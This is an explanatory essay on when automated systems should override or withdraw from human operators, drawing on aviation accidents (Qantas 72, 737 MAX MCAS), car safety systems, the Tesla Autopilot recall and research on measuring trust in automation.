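The computers needed to know the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers lower the nose. In cruise it is normally 2° to 3°. The A330 had three units that each supplied this angle, and the computers checked them against one another as follows:

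- If all three agreed, the computers used the average of the first two.
- If one of the first two differed greatly from the others, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.

Unit 1 then began to send brief false readings, or spikes, of 50.6°. The check handled almost all of them, but if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could treat it as real. Averaging 50.6° with a true reading of 2.1° gives about 26°, far above anything an A330 meets in ordinary flight.

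The captain pulled back on his sidestick as soon as the nose dropped, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. The ATSB calculated that it fell 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in all before it climbed back. Almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, though less violently.

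After the second dive, the flight computers switched to a mode without the stall protection because they had detected so many faults in themselves. Unit 1 kept sending false readings until the aircraft landed, but they could no longer trigger the protection. The captain flew the rest of the way by hand.

This flight allows a rough comparison between warning a crew and overriding it. The same false readings also triggered stall warnings, at least ten of them in the two minutes before the first dive. The crew could see from the other instruments that the aircraft wasn't close to stalling, so they ignored the warnings. They later described the constant alarms as a serious distraction, but nobody was hurt by them. The crew had no chance to reject the false intervention, which injured over a hundred people.

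However, ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. That rate was within what regulators accept for an event this serious. ATSB also thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused a worse outcome. ATSB reports that Airbus redesigned the check so that false data from any one unit no longer affects it.

Losing the protection can also be dangerous. Air France Flight 447 lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic in 2009. Its computers rejected the bad data and switched to a mode with less protection, as Airbus had designed them to. Flight Safety Foundation describes how the startled pilot then unintentionally raised the nose steeply, and the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. The computers on the other flight did harm by acting on bad data, but here rejecting it left the pilots without protection they turned out to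 need.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The engines of the 737 MAX are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward, which affects how the aircraft handles at high angles of attack. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack appeared too high.

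The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5° in about ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, but if the sensor reading was still high, it started again five seconds after they let go. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but this didn't work against MCAS. To stop it for good, pilots had to use two cutout switches, after which they had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

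On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21° too high. The final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) describes how MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose and the captain raised it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who used the trim switches too briefly to offset each activation. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

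A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before, and they used the cutout switches and landed safely. Neither crew had heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. The Indonesian investigators listed that omission and the reliance on one sensor among the factors that contributed to the crash.

Boeing had expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond with an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and several displays showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The crews had to work out which problem was the dangerous one.

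After the crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded airlines of the procedure, but information was again not enough to prevent a disaster. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off, one sensor jumped to about 75° while the other read about 15°. According to the Ethiopian investigators, the crew used the cutout switches but then couldn't raise the nose with the hand wheel. When they turned the electric trim back on, MCAS lowered the nose again, and all 157 people on board died.

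Investigators disagree about how far the crew were also at fault. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued that the Ethiopian report neglected the crew's inadequate use of the trim switches and their failure to manage engine power. Engine power mattered because the manual trim wheel is much harder to turn at high speed. If the NTSB is right, better pilots could have saved the aircraft. But a designer can't count on every crew to do well within a few minutes, near the ground and with alarms sounding.

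Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and not act if they differ by more than 5.5°. The sensors had differed by about 21° on the first flight and 59° on the second, so this check alone would have kept MCAS from acting on either flight. The new version also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and weakly enough that pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the column.

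### Automatic emergency braking

Cars with automatic emergency braking usually warn the driver and then brake if a collision is imminent. Drivers can typically cancel the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator. The evidence that automatic braking helps is unusually good because many cars have had only the warning, which allows a comparison. In the PARTS data, the reduction in front-to-rear crashes was much smaller for those cars than for cars that could also brake.

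Newer systems appear somewhat better. PARTS (2025) estimated a 46% reduction for cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. For crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, it estimated a 9% reduction, well below the 27% IIHS found for pedestrian crashes.

These estimates may miss much of the harm from false interventions. Studies of this kind usually count crashes in which the equipped car hits the one in front. If the equipped car brakes for no reason and the driver behind runs into it, that count leaves out the crash.

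Complaints provide some evidence of false braking. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes truck drivers' reports that the shadow of an overpass or guardrails on a curve triggered braking. In 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. That investigation was still open in November 2026. NHTSA had also begun investigating Honda cars in 2022 after hundreds of similar complaints.

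Nobody can calculate a rate of false braking from figures like these, because many drivers never complain and some probably complain about braking for a real hazard they hadn't noticed. To apply the threshold for false interventions, a regulator would need to know how often the brakes activate and how often they do so unnecessarily. Manufacturers could record both.

Most new American cars already have automatic braking, but regulators and carmakers disagree about how well it must work. In 2024 NHTSA issued a standard that would require automatic braking, including for pedestrians, and a collision warning in all new light vehicles from September 2029. Cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. Carrier Management (2025) reported that NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year, but that carmakers called the requirement unrealistic and challenged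 it in court.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers to September 2031. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown problems at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). A safety group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The extension was still a proposal, although some trade publications reported it as final.

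Automatic braking is harder at high speeds because it must start earlier, when the obstacle is farther away and there is less evidence that the driver won't act. A car that can brake at 0.8 g and is approaching a stationary one at 30 mph has to start braking about 11 metres away, 0.9 seconds before impact. At 62 mph it has to start 49 metres away, 1.8 seconds before impact. A standard that requires more of automatic braking at high speed could therefore produce more false interventions, unless the sensors improve as well.

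FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal includes a procedure for checking that the system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver. This procedure is useful, but it won't catch every malfunction. On Qantas Flight 72, for example, the faulty unit labelled most of its false angle-of-attack readings as valid.

Since July 2024, the European Union's General Safety Regulation has required all new cars to brake automatically for vehicles ahead, and since July 2026 for pedestrians and cyclists too. Drivers must be able to override the braking. They can also switch the system off, but only through a sequence of actions, and it comes back on the next time they start the car.

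### Speed limiters

Emergency braking acts for a few seconds in a rare situation, whereas intelligent speed assistance may oppose the driver on every journey. It reads the speed limit from signs or a digital map, then warns the driver, makes the accelerator harder to press, or stops the car from exceeding the limit. Drivers usually know when they are speeding, so misplaced trust is seldom the problem. The systems are still relevant here because researchers have compared versions that drivers can override with versions they can't.

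Carsten and Tate (2005) predicted that injury accidents would fall by about 10% if every British car had a system that only told drivers the speed limit, and by about 20% if the system enforced the limit and drivers couldn't override it. They based these figures on the known relationship between speed and accidents, not on crash counts, and assumed that the system had the right limit.

In a British trial, 79 people drove cars that held them to the speed limit unless they overrode the system. Lai and Carsten (2012) found that the system reduced speeding, especially extreme speeding, but that drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was perhaps most needed. Similarly, in *Would those who need ISA, use it?* (2006), Jamson found that drivers who were more inclined to speed used a voluntary system less.

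In a Dutch trial by van der Pas and colleagues (2014), some serious speeding offenders had a device that monitored their speed and others had one that restricted it. Both devices reduced speeding, but the one that restricted speed was more effective. The improvement did not last once the devices were off.

The British trial had the same problem. Drivers spent 28 days without the system, 112 days with it holding them to the speed limit, and another 28 without it. In *Can enforced behaviour change attitudes* (2012), Chorlton and Conner reported that drivers' intention to speed was weaker after the trial than before, but that they sped about as much as before once the system was gone. This suggests that a temporary override may not teach people better habits, although the result may not apply to misplaced trust in a machine, which lacks the enjoyment people often get from speeding.

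The EU has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, but it chose one of the weakest versions. A manufacturer can comply with a visual signal followed by a sound or vibration. If the car controls its own speed, the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. Drivers can also switch the system off for the rest of the journey.

There is good reason for this caution, because a car can meet the EU standard while misidentifying the speed limit over as much as 10% of the distance in a road test. If drivers couldn't override the system, a car that misread a sign on a slip road might hold them to 50 km/h as they joined a motorway. If the car only gave a warning, the same mistake would just be annoying. But a rule that lets drivers override the system will probably have little effect on those who speed the most.

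### Why did some overrides work and others fail?

An override only helps people who know what the machine is doing and have the time, attention and strength to stop it. Pilots could disable MCAS with a switch, but 346 people died in the two crashes. The Lion Air crew didn't know what MCAS was doing, and the Ethiopian crew knew more but still couldn't recover. Everyone on the Qantas flight survived even though the captain could do nothing for two seconds, so the ability to override the machine doesn't explain the difference in outcomes.

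The quality of the data matters more. One bad sensor was enough to make MCAS act wrongly, and two sensors failed within 22 months of the aircraft's entry into service. The Airbus failure required both a faulty unit and an unlucky interval between two spikes, a combination known to have occurred once in 28 million flight hours. Redundant sensors help only if the software compares them properly. The 737 MAX also had a second sensor, which was working on both accident flights.

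The harm from an override also depends on how long the machine acts and how much room there is to recover. The command that injured the Qantas passengers lasted less than two seconds and came at 37,000 feet. MCAS acted repeatedly, for up to ten seconds at a time, in aircraft that had just taken off. Auto GCAS also acts close to the ground, but it pulls the aircraft up, and a mistaken pull-up is usually much less harmful than a mistaken dive.

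These systems also differ in whether they use evidence that the person needs help as well as evidence of danger. Auto GCAS activates only after a capable pilot would already have pulled up, and emergency braking usually activates when the driver hasn't braked enough. MCAS responded to the angle-of-attack reading whatever the pilots were doing. A captain raising the nose more than 20 times is strong evidence that he thinks the reading is wrong, but MCAS didn't use that evidence.

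A designer could treat persistent resistance as a reason for the machine to yield. That makes sense for a pilot, who could die if he is wrong and can often check other instruments. It makes less sense for a driver who keeps pressing the accelerator against a speed limiter, because he may simply want to go faster.

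## Should a system withdraw automation from someone who trusts it too much?

Someone who overtrusts automation has given it too much to do, so the system has to hand the task back or refuse to start it, whereas emergency braking takes control from the person. The person then needs enough time to do the task, so the system usually has to withdraw automation while it still seems to be working well.

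### Ten minutes without automation

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short period of manual work makes people better at catching an automated system's mistakes. In a simple flight simulator, participants tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine for malfunctions. The automation missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch. After 40 minutes, some participants had to monitor the engine without automation for ten minutes. Then the automation was turned back on for the rest of the three 30-minute sessions.

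Conference papers collected in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) report that people who monitored the engine manually caught about 75% of malfunctions. With the automation on, they caught only about 32% of the malfunctions it missed, and this drop appeared after about 20 minutes. Experienced pilots' detection rate also fell with automation, but by less, from about 70% to 55%.

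The ten minutes of manual work considerably improved detection of the automation's misses. Eighteen non-pilots were split into three groups. One group kept the automation throughout, another lost it regardless of performance, and in the third, participants lost it only if they caught fewer than 57% of its misses. All three groups had caught about 35% beforehand. In the first ten minutes after the automation returned, the two groups subject to withdrawal caught about 60%, compared with roughly 30% for the group that had kept it.

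This advantage then shrank. In a follow-up experiment, participants had a second period of manual control 20 minutes after the first and kept catching more failures than they had at the start.

These experiments measured detection, not trust. The participants may have done better because they became more sceptical of the automation, or just because they had ten minutes' practice at reading the engine display, which the comparison group didn't get. Either would help a real operator, but practice alone wouldn't correct misplaced trust.

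The benefit may also depend on how long the manual period lasts. In *Effect of Repeated Function Allocation and Reliability on Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007), another small experiment, 54 students did a similar task. Some of them repeatedly took manual control for five minutes after about 20 minutes of automation. They caught more malfunctions and responded faster during the manual periods, but the improvement didn't last once the automation returned. Five minutes may be too short, or the earlier result may be less robust than it looks.

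### What does a manual period cost?

While people work by hand, they lose the malfunctions that the automation would have caught. Let r be the share of malfunctions that the automation catches, and d the share of its misses that the person catches. Together they catch:

r + (1 − r) × d

The table uses the approximate figures from Morrison's collection: people catch 75% of malfunctions by hand, 30% of the automation's misses without a manual period, and 60% after one. The values of r are invented.

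| Malfunctions the automation catches (r) | Caught with automation on | Change during ten manual minutes | Gain in each later ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | +10 points | +15 points |
| 70% | 79% | −4 points | +9 points |
| 90% | 93% | −18 points | +3 points |
| 99% | 99.3% | −24.3 points | +0.3 points |

When automation catches half of all malfunctions, withdrawing it brings a net benefit immediately. At 90%, the benefit would have to last an hour at full strength to make up for the manual period, but in the experiment it was fading within 40 minutes. At 99%, it would have to last more than 13 hours. Withdrawing automation is therefore harder to justify the better it is, although people are also more likely to stop watching it.

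A designer can avoid most of this loss by leaving the automation running in the background during the manual period. The person does the work, and the machine sounds an alarm only if they miss something. This is harder when the machine controls something, because two parties can watch an engine together more easily than they can steer a car together. The table leaves out another reason for manual practice, which is that the operator may one day have to do the whole task without help.

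### Should the system or the user set the level?

The simplest alternative to enforced withdrawal is to let people switch the automation on and off themselves. One experiment in Morrison's collection compared the two arrangements on a tracking task. In some sessions participants chose when to automate the task, and in others the computer switched the automation on and off. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers recorded when one participant used the automation and applied the same schedule to another participant's computer-controlled sessions. A warning appeared on screen before each change the computer made.

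Performance dropped slightly under both arrangements, but by less when participants had control. It also got worse with more switches, which ranged from three to ten in 20 minutes. The results were preliminary, and nobody could overtrust the automation because it was completely reliable, but they suggest that switching itself harms performance. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) likewise argues that the drawbacks of handing control over make constant cycling between manual and automated work a poor long-term strategy.

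Another experiment in the collection came closer to testing whether withdrawal needs to be compulsory. When participants caught too few failures, the system either returned them to manual control or let them refuse the change. Early results showed no clear advantage for either version. If a larger experiment confirmed this, designers could let people refuse and avoid some of their resentment. But participants in a laboratory have little reason to refuse, so the result may not apply to a driver who wants to finish watching a film.

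People can also choose badly when they most need help. In another simulator study in the same collection, tired participants who were managing their fuel poorly seldom switched on the automation that would have managed it for them. They relied on automation too little rather than too much, but the study still shows the weakness of leaving the choice to someone whose judgement has got worse.

*Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018) studied whether people choose the level of automation that suits them. A questionnaire measured 303 students' attentional control, which is the ability to focus on what matters and to shift attention between tasks. Students in the bottom quarter for attentional control wanted a computer to do 67.5% of a hypothetical detection task on average, compared with 61.5% for those in the top quarter.

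Thirty-six of these students then had to tell short flashes and tones from longer ones, with help from a machine that was right 90% of the time. They could choose among four levels of automation, ranging from doing everything themselves to letting the machine's answer stand unless they vetoed it. Students with low attentional control tended to choose more automation, but the overall relationship wasn't statistically significant.

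In a second experiment, Thropp and colleagues assigned the level at which another 32 students worked. These students performed better than those who had a choice, and the researchers conclude that people may want a different amount of control from the amount they need. The comparison is weak because the two groups took part in separate experiments. The averages for the first experiment also appear to include answers that students gave before seeing the machine's, while the averages for the second exclude them.

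The second experiment contains a more reliable comparison. Students who could only veto the machine's answers had a sensitivity (d′) of 2.27, against 1.77 for those who answered first and then saw the machine's answer. But a machine that is right 90% of the time about both targets and non-targets has a sensitivity of about 2.56, so, on average, the students' vetoes made the results worse. They needed to veto fewer answers, so withdrawing the automation would have been a mistake.

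An assigned level of automation can be better than one the person chooses, but only if the designer knows whether the person or the machine is better at the task. Drivers may not welcome an assigned level either way. In a study by Taylor, Garcia and colleagues, people who saw photos and videos of driving scenarios preferred to divide the tasks between themselves and the car rather than have the car do them all.

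### Delaying or withholding AI advice

An AI system that gives advice can return part of a decision to the user without the risk of handing over control of a moving car. It can delay the advice, require people to answer first, or withhold the advice entirely. Srinivasan and Thomason found that forced pauses reduced overreliance when trust was high, which supports delaying advice only when someone seems too ready to accept it.

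Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several measures of this kind on 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups relied less on wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy thinking hard also benefited more than people who don't, though those who don't may most need to be slowed down.

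People who answer before seeing the advice have something to compare it with, and a reason to look again if the two differ. But answering first takes extra time in every case, including the many where the advice is right, and people can still abandon their own answer as soon as they see the machine's.

Withholding advice prevents a person from relying on it too much, but it removes good advice along with bad. In Okamura and Yamada's drone task, making someone who always relied on the drone work by hand would raise performance in a storm by 36 percentage points (from 50% to 86%) and lower it in fine weather by five (from 88% to 83%). Withholding the drone's help would therefore improve average performance if more than about 12% of the cases were storms (5 out of 41).

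That is an easy test to pass, but the drone's designers knew that storms ruined its accuracy. Many AI systems give no such clear sign of when they are wrong. If the system can't distinguish its good advice from its bad, withholding helps only when the person would do better overall without any advice, and then there is little reason to offer it at all. Making people answer first is better here because they still get the good advice.

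### From reminders to lockouts

Many cars can now steer and control their own speed but still need the driver to supervise. They monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both to check that the driver is paying attention. If the driver seems inattentive, the car typically shows a reminder, adds a sound, and makes the alerts more urgent. The last steps are to slow the car to a stop or lock the driver out of the automation.

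In countries that apply it, UN Regulation No. 171 requires cars of this kind to escalate their warnings and to stop if the driver remains unresponsive. The American insurers' institute IIHS looks for similar measures in its safeguard ratings, including a lockout for the rest of the drive if the driver ignores the alerts. In the first of these ratings, published in 2024, it rated 11 of 14 systems as poor.

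Drivers learn how the reminders work. Also in 2024, IIHS reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They usually responded to a reminder within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel, and fewer reminders escalated as the weeks passed. But the longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel after a reminder stopped. They had learned to respond to the reminders, which is only partly the same as paying attention. Even drivers who are looking at the road may not act, as the crashes in Victor and colleagues' test-track study showed.

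A lockout takes away a feature the driver wants, so it is harder to satisfy with a nudge of the wheel than a reminder is. It could deter drivers who find reminders merely annoying, but it could also lead them to cover a camera, hang a weight on the wheel, or stop using a feature that helps them when they use it properly.

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control with automatic steering, already had reminders when the US safety regulator investigated it. *NHTSA's Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) examines 956 crashes where Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of these crashes were fatal.

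For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. According to records of 135 incidents, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact in 82%. These drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for paying attention.

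The investigators had only crashes to study, so the figures leave out attentive drivers who avoided one and can't show how dangerous Autopilot was compared with ordinary driving. But they are good evidence that the reminders let some drivers stop watching the road long enough to crash.

NHTSA also criticised how Autopilot responded when drivers steered. It resisted their steering, and if they steered anyway, it switched its own steering off. Other companies' systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed. Autopilot in effect withdrew its help when drivers got involved, which NHTSA thought could discourage them from doing so.

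In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot and changed the software. According to *NHTSA's Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the remedy had five parts:

- an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever, with which steering by the driver switches off both the automatic steering and the cruise control;
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and similar controls off the highway;
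- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers whom the car has forced out of it three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera is available;
- larger and more prominent alerts on some models.

Only the suspension withdraws automation for longer than a single drive. According to NHTSA, each forced exit follows three strikes for inattention, so a driver would get at least nine strikes before losing Autopilot for a week. The rule is lenient if every strike is correct, but it protects attentive drivers from losing Autopilot because of a few sensor errors.

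Within five months, NHTSA had opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. It had found 20 crashes in cars with the new software: nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had apparently switched the steering off by accident. When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in the timing of warnings before and after the update. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

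Twenty crashes don't show that the remedy failed, because the count was published without the distance those cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, and for the dates of each car's strikes and suspensions. With those data, a researcher could compare the same drivers before and after a suspension to see whether it changed how they drove.

In September 2026, almost three years after the recall, Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that a member of Congress was asking the regulator to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system.

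### Handing over or stopping

Withdrawing automation gives control to someone who may be distracted, asleep or out of practice. NHTSA's Tesla investigation shows how quickly a crash can follow. In 55 of the crashes it studied in detail, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering without meaning to or realizing it, while the cruise control kept the car at speed. Forty-three of these cars crashed less than five seconds after they stopped keeping to their lane.

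These withdrawals were accidental, so a deliberate one with a loud warning should work better. But some drivers in the takeover studies that Stanton and colleagues reviewed needed up to 15 seconds to resume control, so five seconds would be too short for them however loud the warning. Withdrawing only part of the automation may also be worse than withdrawing all of it. Tesla's single-pull option addresses this by switching off the cruise control as well, so the car slows and the driver can feel that something has changed.

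People can take back a task without doing it worse. In one of the simulator experiments in Morrison's collection, 24 non-pilots worked for ten minutes with one task automated and then did everything by hand again. They performed no worse than before, and on average slightly better. But they were at a desk, had been without the task for only ten minutes, and had been busy with the other tasks the whole time, none of which is true of a driver who has been asleep.

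A designer can avoid much of the danger of withdrawing automation by delaying the withdrawal until the drive is over. If a week-long Autopilot lockout starts after the car has parked, the driver doesn't have to take over steering mid-drive. The driver starts the next drive alert, or at least knowing that they have to steer. The car can leave emergency braking on during the lockout, because overtrust in automatic steering is no reason to remove protection against a crash.

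Some drivers can't wait until the end of the journey, either because they aren't responding or because the automation is reaching its limits. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, offer a way of thinking about this case. They describe how much the driver and the car each fall short of being able to do the whole driving task, on a scale from 0 (fully able) to 1 (unable to contribute). With DID for the driver's deficit and VED for the vehicle's, the cumulative deficit is:

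CD = VED + DID − 1

If CD is above zero, the driver and car together can't do the task, and Halin and colleagues suggest that the car could make a safety stop as CD approaches zero. Suppose a drowsy driver has a deficit of 0.7 and the car has a deficit of 0.2. CD is −0.1, so together they can just do the task. If the car withdrew part of its help and its deficit rose to 0.6, CD would rise to 0.3 and they could no longer do it. Withdrawing help would therefore be dangerous, however much the driver overtrusted the car.

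The formula is a simplification that assumes the driver and car cooperate perfectly and holds the difficulty of the road constant. With the automation completely off, it counts any deficit in the driver as a shortfall, although a slightly tired person can drive safely on an empty road. Halin and colleagues also say that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure these quantities in a moving car. They have not tested their theory with drivers.

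In practice, the choice between handing control to the driver and stopping the car depends on which is more likely to cause a crash. If stopping in a traffic lane led to a collision once in 200 times, handing over would be better only if the driver would crash less often than that. An alert driver with half a minute's notice might well do so, but a driver who has ignored two alerts almost certainly wouldn't, so in that case the car should stop, preferably on the shoulder. If the driver responds while the car is slowing, it can still hand over once they are steering and looking at the road.

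Stopping needs working automation, so it isn't always possible. A car whose cameras can't see through fog may be unable to find the shoulder or detect a vehicle in its way. *Associated Press' Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that NHTSA was examining nine crashes in which Full Self-Driving did not quickly alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor conditions. Tesla said newer software would have prevented three of them.

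On slippery roads there may be no time for either choice. In 53 of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the car lost traction and generally left its lane almost immediately. The automation would have had to slow down or hand over control before the slippery stretch, or stay off in such weather. Keeping it off is the safest form of withdrawal because the driver is already in control.

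## How can a system tell that trust is miscalibrated?

A car might suspend automatic steering because its driver trusts it too much, or stop because the driver can't take over. Enforced changes of authority like these depend on three estimates: how much the person trusts the automation or is ready to act without it, how well the person would do the task, and how well the machine would do it. The system has to infer all three because no sensor measures them directly.

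### Asking people and watching what they do

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the usual measures into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. Self-reports are the most direct, because trust is an attitude and people can describe their attitudes. But people can't fill in a 12-item questionnaire while driving, so researchers usually hand it out afterwards. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) warns that such answers may miss changes from moment to moment. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) points out that self-reports also require people to recognise their own trust and report it without bias.

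Behaviour is easier to record during a task. Okamura and Yamada's software, for example, inferred overtrust from repeated poor choices. But *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that two people may rely on a machine in the same way even if only one of them considers it trustworthy. Okamura and Yamada also acknowledge that behaviour may reveal nothing while the person and the machine aren't interacting. For example, a car has very little evidence of a driver's trust if the driver hasn't touched the controls for 20 minutes on an empty motorway.

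The trust people report in automation often doesn't match how much they use it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), seventeen US Army aviators did four simulated tasks at once, with automation that was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. They could switch it on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor the trust they reported after each trial significantly predicted how much they used it, and they didn't use the more reliable version significantly more.

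The aviators did accept more prompts when their workload was higher. A system that treated accepted prompts as a sign of trust would have overestimated trust when the aviators were busy. With only 17 people, the study could have missed a modest link between trust and use, but a modest link would not be enough for a system that judges one person at a time.

One reason for the mismatch is that use also depends on self-confidence. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. Okamura and Yamada's definition of overtrust also compares the two (P_trust against P̂_man), but a questionnaire about the machine measures only the first.

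### Gaze and physiological signals

A camera can record where people look without interrupting them. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people looked at an automated task less often when they trusted the automation's performance more. It found no such relationship for trust based on how the automation worked or what it was for.

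Looking away from the automation is sensible if the automation is reliable and the person has other work to do. The system can classify looking away as overtrust only if it has a good estimate of its own reliability, because that affects how often the automation needs checking.

Physiological signals are also continuous, but they are harder to interpret. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance, a sign of less emotional arousal, goes with more trust. But a drowsy driver may also be less aroused without trusting the car more. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception and System* (2025), researchers led some participants to expect a risky automated drive and others a safe one. At one point in a drive with navigation errors, heart rate rose abruptly in the high-risk group and fell in the low-risk group. The low-risk group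 probably didn't trust the car more after it made errors, so a slower pulse doesn't necessarily mean more trust.

Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their analysis because these measures reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. Physiological measures may be more useful for detecting drowsiness or overload, which affect whether a person can take over.

### Trust, use and readiness

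Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a car must distinguish several facts about its driver. The paper synthesizes earlier research on cars that converse with drivers and adapt to their answers, and reports no new experiment. In its main example, a car approaches roadworks and asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances at the road and says "I'm ready." The glance may show understanding or mere compliance, and the reply may express confidence in the car, willingness to cooperate or actual ability to drive.

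| What the car wants to know | Possible evidence | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | A rating or comment | The driver praises the car but won't let it overtake |
| Willingness to delegate | Agreeing to let the car drive | The driver agrees because they are tired |
| Actual use | Time with the automation on | The driver leaves it on but watches it closely |
| Readiness to take over | Looking at the road, then steering well | The driver looks but doesn't notice which lane is closed |

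A car that treats low trust as miscalibrated trust can take control from a driver who should keep it. Suppose a driver distrusts automatic steering, switches it off on a winding road and drives well. The car correctly detects low trust, treats it as a problem and takes over the steering. But if she steers better than the car on that road, her distrust is justified, and the intervention gives the task to the worse driver. Even if she were wrong about the car, she would still be fully able to drive, so there would be no emergency to justify an override.

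The opposite mistake, taking a driver's willingness as proof of ability, is more dangerous. A driver who likes the car, uses it daily and readily agrees to take over may be half asleep. His cooperation is genuine, but it doesn't show that he can steer around roadworks.

### How well would the person or the machine do?

The most direct way to estimate a person's ability is to record how often they succeed by hand in similar conditions. But the people who rely on automation most make the fewest manual attempts, and someone who always uses it makes none, so the system has the least data on the skill of the people whose behavior most suggests overtrust. It can use other people's average instead, as Okamura and Yamada's software did, but the estimate will be wrong for anyone who is unusually good or bad at the task.

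Skill also varies with the person's condition. Halin and colleagues suggest estimating the driver's deficit as a weighted average of drowsiness, distraction, workload, emotions and intoxication. An average can hide a serious problem, because with equal weights a driver who was completely asleep but otherwise unimpaired would have a deficit of only 0.2 out of 1. As an alternative, they mention checking whether the driver has taken in enough information for the current road. This would count the sleeping driver as inattentive, but the car would have to know what information the road requires.

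Engineers can estimate a machine's ability from tests, and the machine can adjust that estimate for conditions such as rain. The estimate fails when the machine meets conditions that the tests left out or when it doesn't detect a fault. The estimate can also become outdated. Feng warns that after a software update changes what a car can do, a stored profile of the driver may mislead both the driver and the car.

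### A controller that adjusts what people see

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a system that continuously estimates human trust and workload. It uses the estimates to adjust what they call transparency, the amount of information a robot shows with its advice, without taking control from anyone.

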